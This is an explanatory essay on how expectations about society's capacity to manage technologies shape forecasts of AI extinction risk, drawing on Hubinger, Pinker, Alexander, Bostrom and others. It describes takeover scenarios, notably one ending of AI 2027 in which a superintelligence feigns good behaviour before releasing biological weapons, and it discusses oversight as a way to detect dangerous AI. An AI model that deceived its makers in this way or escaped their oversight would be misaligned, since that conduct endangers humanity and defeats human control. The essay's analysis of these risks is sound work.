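# Optimism and pessimism about managing powerful technologies, and how they shape forecasts of catastrophe

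## How expectations about society enter a forecast of catastrophe

People who study dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes estimate the chance that one of them will kill a large share of humanity. Their estimates can differ a hundredfold, partly because they disagree about what the technology can do. Much of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether governments, companies and the public will bring the technology under control in time. In this debate, optimists expect that they will, while pessimists doubt it.

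The debate reached a wide public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8 from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after three years there and at its rival OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI system's goals to match what people intend), replied within a day that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano also saw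 a "meaningful risk", though of an irreversible loss of control rather than extinction.

Others thought the figure ridiculous. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reprinted Hubinger's post and wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". The columnist Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepted that anxiety about AI was rational but found the public argument during those ten days absurd and irresponsible.

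It was not always clear which forecast people were arguing about. Coxon had written of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, attacked Hubinger's number but moved the deadline to 2030. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, gave the number as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's post. Adding that condition changes the forecast greatly, because the figure then describes a world in which society fails to act. Hubinger's own figure already reflects whatever he expects society to do, though a reader cannot tell how much that is.

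### What a 10% chance of a single event means

The probability of a repeatable event can be a frequency. A fair die, for example, shows a six about once in six throws. Human extinction can happen only once, so a probability assigned to it is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief. Someone with a credence of 10% finds the event about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. People in the AI industry use "P(doom)" for their credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects).

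Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance also gives a 90% chance that it won't happen, so if everyone is alive and well in 2036, that alone will not prove Hubinger wrong. Spread evenly, the figure comes to roughly 1% a year. The usual way to check a forecaster is to collect many events they rated at 10% and see whether about a tenth of them occurred, but no such collection exists for extinctions. The number still matters because even a small change in the risk affects many lives. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he does not know how worried to be, but calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

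In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects to publishing any such figures. He points out that epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic could compare earlier outbreaks, study populations and rely on tested mechanisms, whereas nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold accepts that credences help people compare beliefs and revise them in response to news, but he thinks they do harm when the public mistakes them for measurements. He is right that the 10% is a credence and not a measurement, but his objection does not supply a lower number. Anyone who calls 10% absurd also holds a credence, presumably a much smaller one, and has no observed extinctions to base it on either.

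What forecasters normally do when a case is new is to start from a base rate: how often events of that kind have happened before. To get one they must choose a reference class, the set of past cases that they will treat as similar, and here the choice does most of the work. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, and one knew nothing about its frequency beforehand, the chance that it occurs on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose someone counts ten past technologies that serious people feared might end humanity (the ten is an invented figure). None did, so the chance for the next one is 1/12, or about 8%. Someone else counts years instead. *Homo sapiens* has existed for around 300,000 of them without dying out, and the same reasoning makes the chance of extinction in the next ten years about 1 in 30,000.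 Both people used the record honestly and their answers differ by a factor of 2,500. (Both counts are also flattering, since only survivors can do the counting.)

Base rates drawn from past technologies already reflect how people adapted to them, through repairs, safety rules, lawsuits, substitutes and changed habits. Forecasters who find these base rates reassuring assume that adaptation will work about as well and as fast next time. Pessimists often doubt this assumption even when they accept the historical record.

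In *The contagion of fear*, the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) answers Hubinger with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The maxim is sound for someone whose starting credence is very low, but it does not determine what the starting credence should be, because whether the claim is extraordinary depends on the reference class.

### Three things that "optimism" runs together

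The word "optimist" has at least three uses in these arguments. It can describe someone who believes a technology will advance fast, someone who believes society will manage it well, or someone with a lasting tendency to expect good outcomes whatever the subject, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. A person can be an optimist in any one of these senses without being one in the other two.

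Coxon and Hubinger have the highest expectations of the technology but lack confidence in how the companies are handling it. Coxon thinks AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". Coxon's alarm depends on that belief, because a person who expected AI to stall would have no reason to resign over it.

Cantrill's position is nearly the reverse. His confidence rests on human control of the physical world and does not require high hopes for AI. He argues that AI acts only through machines that people have engineered to stay accountable to people, and that the robots an extinction would seem to need cannot do the job and do not look likely to in time.

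The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander disagree almost entirely about the technology. Pinker holds that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated upwards, and that any system is good at some problems, bad at others, and limited by what observation and experiment can teach it. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of models has beaten the last, including on tasks where Pinker doubted it would, and that nobody has a good argument for placing AI's limit just below human ability. Alexander has the stronger case on the record so far. But even if the two agreed about that limit, they could still disagree about whether governments would cope.

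A low P(doom) does not show that its holder expects society to manage AI well. Marcus is the most instructive case. He gives a low estimate of extinction, but *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his warning that AI will lead to deaths, and that neither self-regulation by companies nor the White House's safety frameworks will be enough. He also thinks that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. He doubts extinction because he has never seen a convincing account of how a hostile machine would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it.

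In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Carl Franzen, a technology journalist and lifelong enthusiast, expects any AI strong enough to threaten humanity to be wise enough to value it. He fears what people will do to each other with weaker AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as both important and manageable. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the label doesn't imply that AI will matter little.

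A person's temperament may not match their expectations about technology or society. A cheerful person may expect AI research to stall soon and legislators to mismanage whatever it produces, while a gloomy person may trust safety inspectors after spending years around them.

### A worked example: four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to see where each kind of expectation enters the number. They describe four routes by which humanity might survive AI:

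- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: very powerful AI arrives, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: very powerful AI with dangerous goals arrives, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity needs only one of these to work, so doom requires all four to fail. The chance of doom is the chance that the technical plateau fails, multiplied by the chance that a ban fails given that first failure, the chance that alignment fails given the first two, and the chance that oversight fails given the first three. With a 50% chance of failure at each step, the chance of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. With 90%, it is about 66%. The table gives the chances of failure for five imaginary forecasters from the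 paper.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau fails | Ban fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of failure at each step is nine times the strong optimist's, so over four steps the pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that multiple to the chance of survival, which is only about three times as high for the strong optimist as for the pessimist. They consider the strong optimist's position unreasonable. They calculate that even someone who gives an 80% chance to one plateau or the other must be at least 75% sure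 of alignment or oversight to keep the probability of doom below 5%.

None of these figures can be compared directly with Hubinger's, because Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom. Small risks accumulate over that span. A 0.1% annual chance that oversight fails comes to 1% in ten years and 63% in a thousand. A person could therefore accept the moderate optimist's 6.25% for the long run and still think Hubinger's ten-year figure far too high.

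The chance of a ban depends almost entirely on how society behaves. Decision-makers would have to become convinced that the danger outweighs the benefits, and then coordinate even though each had an incentive to race ahead. Oversight is partly an engineering problem, but it also depends on inspectors, regulators and operators, all of whom make mistakes. Alignment depends on companies as well as on technical work, because they might not be satisfied with a harmless AI that had no interest in serving them. Cappelen and colleagues expect that they would then build one they could exploit. A technical plateau also depends partly on society, since research needs money and talent and is shaped by norms.

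Two forecasters can agree about the science and still reach very different estimates of P(doom). In an invented example, both give the technical plateau an 80% chance of failing and alignment a 50% chance. One expects little of governments, and gives a ban a 95% chance of failing and oversight an 80% chance. The other gives them 60% and 20%. The first forecaster's P(doom) is about 30%, and the second's is just under 5%.

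In their replies to Hubinger, Gold, Cantrill and Marcus all say that people who train AI models have no special knowledge of infrastructure, government or how complex systems fail. That objection seems right for the ban and for much of oversight. It is weaker for alignment, because there Hubinger was reporting on his own field.

The formula multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails *once the earlier ones have failed*, but it is very easy to use the chance that a safeguard fails regardless of the others. In a footnote to the preprint, Cappelen and colleagues describe a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue by boat. The castaway needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. If a storm kept the first boat in port, the second is probably in port as well.

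Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to have competent institutions, where each of the four safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, or incompetent ones, where each has a 90% chance. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying as if the failures were independent gives the familiar 6.25% chance that all four fail. The correct figure is about 33%, the average of the strong optimist's 0.01% and the pessimist's 65.6%. If three safeguards fail, the institutions are almost certainly incompetent, so the fourth has about a 90% chance of failing too.

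One safeguard's failure can also make another's success more likely, in which case multiplying their separate chances of failure overstates the danger. For example, an accident that oversight fails to prevent might frighten governments into a ban. Cappelen and colleagues worry about the converse, that safety measures which prevent small accidents will also prevent the alarm that leads to a ban. Whether links of this kind are stronger than those that make safeguards fail together depends on how societies react.

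The list of four ways to survive may also be too short. Marcus's doubt that even a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone suggests a further one. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) summarises an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan that also suggests one. They rely partly on using AI to fend off AI attacks and on helping infrastructure and institutions recover afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues allow for adding such a route. If it had an even chance of working after everything else failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to about 3%.

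Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether the record of managing earlier technologies is a good guide to the next one, whether anyone could repair the first serious failure, and whether governments and companies would act before it happened. Studies have found a wide gap between different groups' forecasts, and optimists and pessimists also disagree about which groups to trust and how much any forecast reflects the forecaster's temperament.

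## The optimists' case: societies learn to control what they invent

Optimists about society usually expect people to learn to control a new machine or chemical after it injures someone. Once the injuries become visible, the victims and their relatives complain, sue and buy something else. The makers face damages and lost sales, so they pay engineers to find out what went wrong. Legislators turn the engineers' findings into rules, insurers refuse to cover firms that ignore those rules, and other firms start selling protection. This doesn't require anyone to be especially wise or kind, but people must be able to make it expensive for others to hurt them.

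The steam boiler went through nearly every step of this process. By the late 1840s, boiler explosions on American riverboats had killed more than two thousand people. As the historian John Burke recounts in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the federal government had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia during the 1830s to find out why boilers burst, and its experiments ruled out several popular theories. An 1838 law required courts to treat an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but the inspections it required were weak and explosions continued. Congress passed a much stronger law in 1852, requiring pressure tests and licensed engineers. In 1866 a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began to insure boilers and sent out its own inspectors because explosions now cost it money. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard boiler code in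 1915.

That was more than a century after the first commercial steamboat. Optimists can admit that the delay was long and deadly, because they claim only that societies eventually gain control. A forecast that scaled up the deaths of the 1840s in proportion to the number of boilers would have been far too high, because it would have left out what people did in response to the deaths.

### Trial and error against prior restraint

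The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky turned this pattern into an argument about policy in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which compared two strategies. Under "anticipation", a government tries to predict dangers and prevent them. Under "resilience", a society builds its ability to cope with dangers once they appear, and learns from them. Taken to its limit, anticipation means nobody may try anything new until someone has shown it to be safe. Wildavsky thought this rule would make people less safe.

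Wildavsky's main reason was that the same things protect people and endanger them. Jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run and lowers it for the rest of the week. A vaccine saves many people and injures a few. A regulator who looks only at the harm a new product might do will reject some products that would have saved more lives than they took, and the people who die without them will never know that they could have been saved. Wildavsky also doubted that anyone could list in advance how a new technology would fail. People find out by trying it, preferably in many places and on a small scale, so that mistakes happen early and do little damage.

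He also argued that money spent guarding against one predicted disaster does little good if a different one occurs. Hospitals, engineers, savings and general scientific knowledge help against almost any disaster, and richer societies have more of them. So a restriction that slows growth leaves a society less able to cope with other disasters, even when it prevents the accident it was aimed at.

Wildavsky accepted that prevention is the better strategy when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. He objected to using it as the general rule for dangers that people understand poorly. This makes his argument awkward to apply to AI, where both sides say that nobody understands the danger well. Wildavsky would treat that ignorance as a reason to rely on resilience, while many pessimists treat it as a reason to stop.

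The physicist David Deutsch makes a more sweeping claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he defends what he calls the principle of optimism, that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. If the laws of physics do not forbid some improvement, he argues, then people lack only the knowledge to achieve it. Steven Pinker borrows one of Deutsch's examples in a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Before people could make fire, some must have died of cold while lying on top of the materials for making it. Pinker quotes Deutsch as writing that the weather killed them "in a parochial sense", but the deeper explanation was that they did not know how to use what they had.

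I find no fault in this as a reason to keep looking for solutions, but it is much weaker as a forecast, because the people in the example froze to death even though their problem was solvable.

Deutsch does not promise that knowledge will come in time. He also rejects long-range probabilities of doom, such as the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation had a 50% chance of surviving this century. He argues that the outcome depends on discoveries nobody can foresee. If that argument works, it also rules out confident estimates that the risk is low.

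### A bet on five metals

The best-known test of this kind of optimism was a bet about scarcity. In the late 1960s, the biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted that population growth would outrun food supplies and cause mass starvation. The economist Julian Simon argued that people respond to scarcity by finding more of a resource, using less of it or replacing it. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper, and Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted.

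Ehrlich's side chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the parties imagined buying $200 worth of each in September 1980. Ten years later they would price the same quantities again, adjusted for inflation. If the total rose above $1,000, Simon would pay the excess, and if it fell below, Ehrlich's side would pay the shortfall. Simon took the riskier position, since a price can rise without limit but can't fall below zero.

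The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 because the basket had lost about 58% of its value.

Simon's win was partly luck. Prices were high in 1980 after a decade of commodity booms, a recession followed, and a cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the wager for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten. Ten years of metal prices are evidently weak evidence of who understands scarcity. The longer record favors Simon more, because famines on the scale Ehrlich predicted did not come and the world did not run out of any of the five metals, though mines came to produce far more of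 them each year.

In 1995 Simon offered to bet on almost any measure of human welfare. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider instead proposed fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because those trends described the condition of the planet, and he wanted to bet on how well people would live. The exchange shows much of what divides optimists from their critics, since Simon expected people to do well even if the conditions around them got worse.

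Metals are also an unusually easy case for adaptation. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises at once, and the people affected can mine more copper or use less. The owners of a leaking laboratory get no such signal, and most of the people it endangers have no dealings with it.

### Threats as problems to be solved

In the essay from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker applies the same reasoning to the end of the world. He accepts that some threats are real but says people should treat them as "problems to be solved" rather than as apocalypses in waiting. He repeats Simon's account of resources almost exactly, arguing that scarcity raises prices, which encourages people to conserve, dig deeper or find substitutes. He also says that population growth slows as countries escape poverty. He considers climate change and nuclear war unsolved, but says people have already mapped out ways to deal with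 both.

Technology also removes natural dangers. Earlier humans could do nothing about an asteroid, but people today can track one and might be able to nudge it off course. Pinker concludes that technology has made this a uniquely safe era. The asteroid example isn't enough to show this, because the era is safer only if the new dangers are smaller than the ones technology has removed, and people disagree about how large the new dangers are.

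Pinker puts AI in a different class, with the "Y2K bug". In the 1990s, many experts feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. Pinker counts this as a false alarm rather than a successful adaptation, because many countries and small businesses that had made no preparations had no trouble either. So his optimism about AI in 2018 came less from faith in regulators than from a belief that there was little to regulate.

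He gave two reasons for that belief. The first was that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Evolution gave humans both, but a designed intelligence need not have both. The second was that the disaster stories require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. This second reason is a claim about society, because it assumes that companies will test properly, that tests will reveal how a system behaves once it has real power, and that a company will act on a bad result even when a rival is close behind.

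By March 2023 Pinker was complaining that talk of an AI threat had become disconnected from real AI and from the history of technology. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he described its reasoning as a chain of abstract steps with "one dubious assumption after another". Long chains deserve suspicion because each added step can only lower the probability of the whole, but a forecast that AI will remain safe can have just as many steps.

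His position in 2026 gives society more to do. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, still calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous, including the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips, but his subtitle grants that the dangers of AI are real. His long November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), separates AI safety from AI doom and disputes Scott Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, says that Pinker's safeguards include liability and payment for harm, and that he takes comfort in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that humans supply. Robbins has Alexander answering that humans will hand that power over. She also has the two men agreeing, more than their tone suggests, that AI should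 be regulated but not banned.

### What Pinker's record on AI shows

In an open letter of October 2026, Alexander traced Pinker's doubts about further progress to 2019 and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A long argument by email followed in 2022. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalled that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In one blunder, GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would answer such questions correctly, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. By October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

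The third case comes from a 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT replace human writers?* Pinker observed that the models of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". He was wrong to treat this mistake as a sign of a lasting limit, though his prediction was modest if taken literally, since progress can be fast without being exponential, and whether it counts as exponential depends on what one measures.

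Alexander also responds to the claim that intelligence is not a single quantity. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals. He argues that, likewise, the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in any of these tasks.

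This record seriously weakens the Y2K comparison, because Pinker can no longer rely on the machine being too weak to matter. It does not weaken the steam boiler example. Still, the optimist's sequence begins with people noticing a danger, and someone who has underestimated a technology several times in a row is likely to notice late.

### Powerful AI in a slow-moving society

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a version of the optimists' case that does not depend on AI being weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation called STABL, they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they claim that its effects will come at the much slower speed at which people and organisations change.

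Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart whose two axes are how seriously someone takes AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues find this view among the heads of AI companies and, to their surprise, among some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously want to fit AI to existing professions and rules, and may resist improvements such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues think few people take both seriously.

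Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but a drug must still go through clinical trials that take years. Many sceptics stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether some of the testing could be done in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change to allow it. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform, so they don't promise that problems will resolve themselves.

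Kapoor and colleagues also question how fast AI can speed up its own development. Models have improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, but the researchers see a growing gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is sensible because Pinker's examples became outdated.

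The bottleneck argument is stronger for benefits than for harms. Clinical trials hold up a medicine, but a person who wants to release a poison does not apply for a licence. Such a person still faces practical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials and equipment, though regulators and cautious managers supply much of the delay in the medical example and none of it here. (Whether AI's effects will spread slowly enough for governments to keep up is a separate dispute.)

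Kapoor and colleagues propose investing in defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think that aligning the leading companies' models, or keeping highly capable ones out of the wrong hands, can be enough. In their view, society also needs to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. They call this resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk and want to make it central.

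The neglect may be ending, at least in funding. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reported that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", and that British searches for "AI resilience" had risen by 4,500% in a year. But committed money does not yet protect a hospital or a power grid, and Kapoor and colleagues described resilience as neglected relative to other defences, which have their own funding.

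Wildavsky also wrote about resilience 38 years earlier, but he expected it to grow largely out of freedom to experiment and the wealth that this freedom produces. Kapoor and colleagues want people to build resilience deliberately against dangers that have not fully arrived, which requires a good deal of what Wildavsky called anticipation.

### Survivable errors and timely feedback

Every version of the case depends on people surviving and discovering their mistakes. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky quotes the philosopher Robert Goodin's objection that trial and error is suitable only where the errors will be small and people can recognise and correct them promptly. Goodin thought nuclear power met neither condition. Wildavsky argued that demanding such assurances before every trial would have prevented most of the learning that made societies safer.

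An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on Goodin's first condition. Suppose a technology fails once a year at first, and people learn enough from each failure to halve the rate. The average waits for the first five failures are one, two, four, eight and sixteen years. Trial and error works well here, since after about 31 years the technology fails only once in 32 years. Now suppose each failure also has some chance of wiping out humanity. With the same rate of learning, the probability that humanity survives all five failures is 95% if that chance is 1%, 59% if it is 10%, and about 3% if it is 50%.

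Slow feedback also increases the damage. If one failure happens each year and the harm from each takes twenty years to show, about twenty failures will have happened before anyone learns from the first.

Liability also has a limit, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost a company $1 trillion. If the company were worth $1 trillion, any further deaths would cost its shareholders nothing more. Lawsuits can make a firm careful about accidents it would survive, but they add little reason to fear a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its worth. To prevent such catastrophes, optimists have to rely on rules, defences and the consciences of the people in charge.

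Optimists can reply that large disasters rarely happen without smaller ones first. A technology able to kill billions of people would probably kill hundreds beforehand, and the alarm would start the process of learning to control it. Even Deutsch's optimism depends on a similar assumption, since he has suggested that the basic moral rule is never to destroy the means of correcting mistakes.

*AI 2027*, the forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025 and that Pinker mocks at the start of his November essay, describes how the warning might never come. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI behaves well, and its makers come to believe that they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and share prices soar. Then, in mid-2030, it releases biological weapons that spread silently before they kill. Until then, customers are happy and nobody has an injury to complain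 about or sue over.

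## The pessimists' case: some technologies allow no second attempt

In that ending of *AI 2027*, the first injury anyone notices is also the last. Pessimists think a few technologies could fail in this way, and they can think so while accepting most of what optimists say about steam boilers. Stated carefully, their argument is:

1. Societies learned to control earlier technologies by surviving the first failures and correcting whatever had caused them.
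2. Some technologies could fail for the first time in a way that leaves nobody to learn from it.
3. Competition between companies or states pushes people to build such technologies even when they know the danger.
4. So past success at controlling technology is weak evidence that people will control these ones.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 explains why it matters, since a technology that nobody builds can't hurt anyone.

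If people must get a technology right on the first attempt, forecasters should ask how often people have done that before. The steam boiler, one of the optimists' examples, then counts against them, because effective laws came only after many deaths. Optimists can reply that the record is biased against them, because historians have little to describe when people prevent a danger from the start.

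None of this shows that catastrophe is likely. Someone could accept all four steps and still give catastrophe a 1% chance, because a shortage of evidence for safety isn't evidence of danger. To defend a high probability, a pessimist has to show that a particular technology fits premise 2 and that people's precautions will probably fail.

### Nick Bostrom's urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful choice.

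Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have warned other physicists without telling them how to make the bomb. If the government had closed every physics department, the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some of them would have worked it out. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, after a few cities had been destroyed, the authorities might have confiscated glass and batteries and executed people who hid them.

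Treaties and inspections deserve some credit for the small number of nuclear states, as Bostrom accepts. But societies had time to write those treaties because uranium happens to be hard to enrich by nature.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. He roughly estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take one such person or thousands. If the number required could lie anywhere across four factors of ten, with each factor equally likely, halving the number of willing people makes a difference in only about 7.5% of cases.

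Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what they forbid, no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

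He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to hit back |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
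| 0 | People go ahead because they believe the technology is safe, and they are wrong | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" |

The developers of the atomic bomb checked in time for a possible disaster of type 0. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might conceivably ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the bomb, ordered calculations, which showed that it would not. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this. Optimists can fairly cite this as a first attempt that people got right.

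Bostrom compares the calculation about the atmosphere with one made before the Castle Bravo test of 1954. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and were certain it would fall between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the scientists made their mistake in this calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

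Bostrom also uses the fear of igniting the atmosphere to illustrate premise 3. Suppose the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition, and settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The Americans would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and he thinks they might have gone ahead. Even if neither side wants the disaster, each may take the risk if it expects its rival to, because stopping would leave the danger in place and give the rival the bomb. Optimists can point out that both sides would burn, which gives both a reason to agree to wait, though each would also need a way to check that the other was waiting.

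### The dangers of Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom argues that general protection would require policing good enough to stop almost anyone before they act, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. The authorities would have to build the system before a new weapon was discovered, because instructions for making it could spread within days.

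He does not claim that the benefits would outweigh the harms. A despot could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against anyone who lives or thinks differently. If a world government adopted a bad ideology, there might be no country left where people could try something better.

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepted looking for overlooked benefits of stronger government, but wanted people to look for overlooked harms as well. Optimists can take this further. Bostrom counts institutional designs and ideologies as technologies, so by his definition total surveillance is another ball in the urn, and it might be a black one. A tyranny that could see every plot against it might last indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

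The urn metaphor also poorly represents how inventions affect one another, as when a vaccine makes a virus less dangerous. Bostrom accepts this too. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that a defence arrives before the danger or soon after it. Unlike the optimists, he doubts that a defence will always be possible.

### Hans Jonas's rule for acting on fear

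People have to decide what to do without knowing whether the urn holds a black ball. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had proposed a rule for such decisions in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. The rule, quoted in Dinneen's *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014), is that people should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas's reason was that the stakes of modern technology are enormous and people are poor at foreseeing its effects. He based the rule on the axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence or the "essence" of humanity as a whole.

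Jonas thought people readily fear a nuclear war that would kill them but feel little about a slow disaster that will befall strangers in the distant future. He concluded that they had a duty to imagine such disasters and let themselves be frightened.

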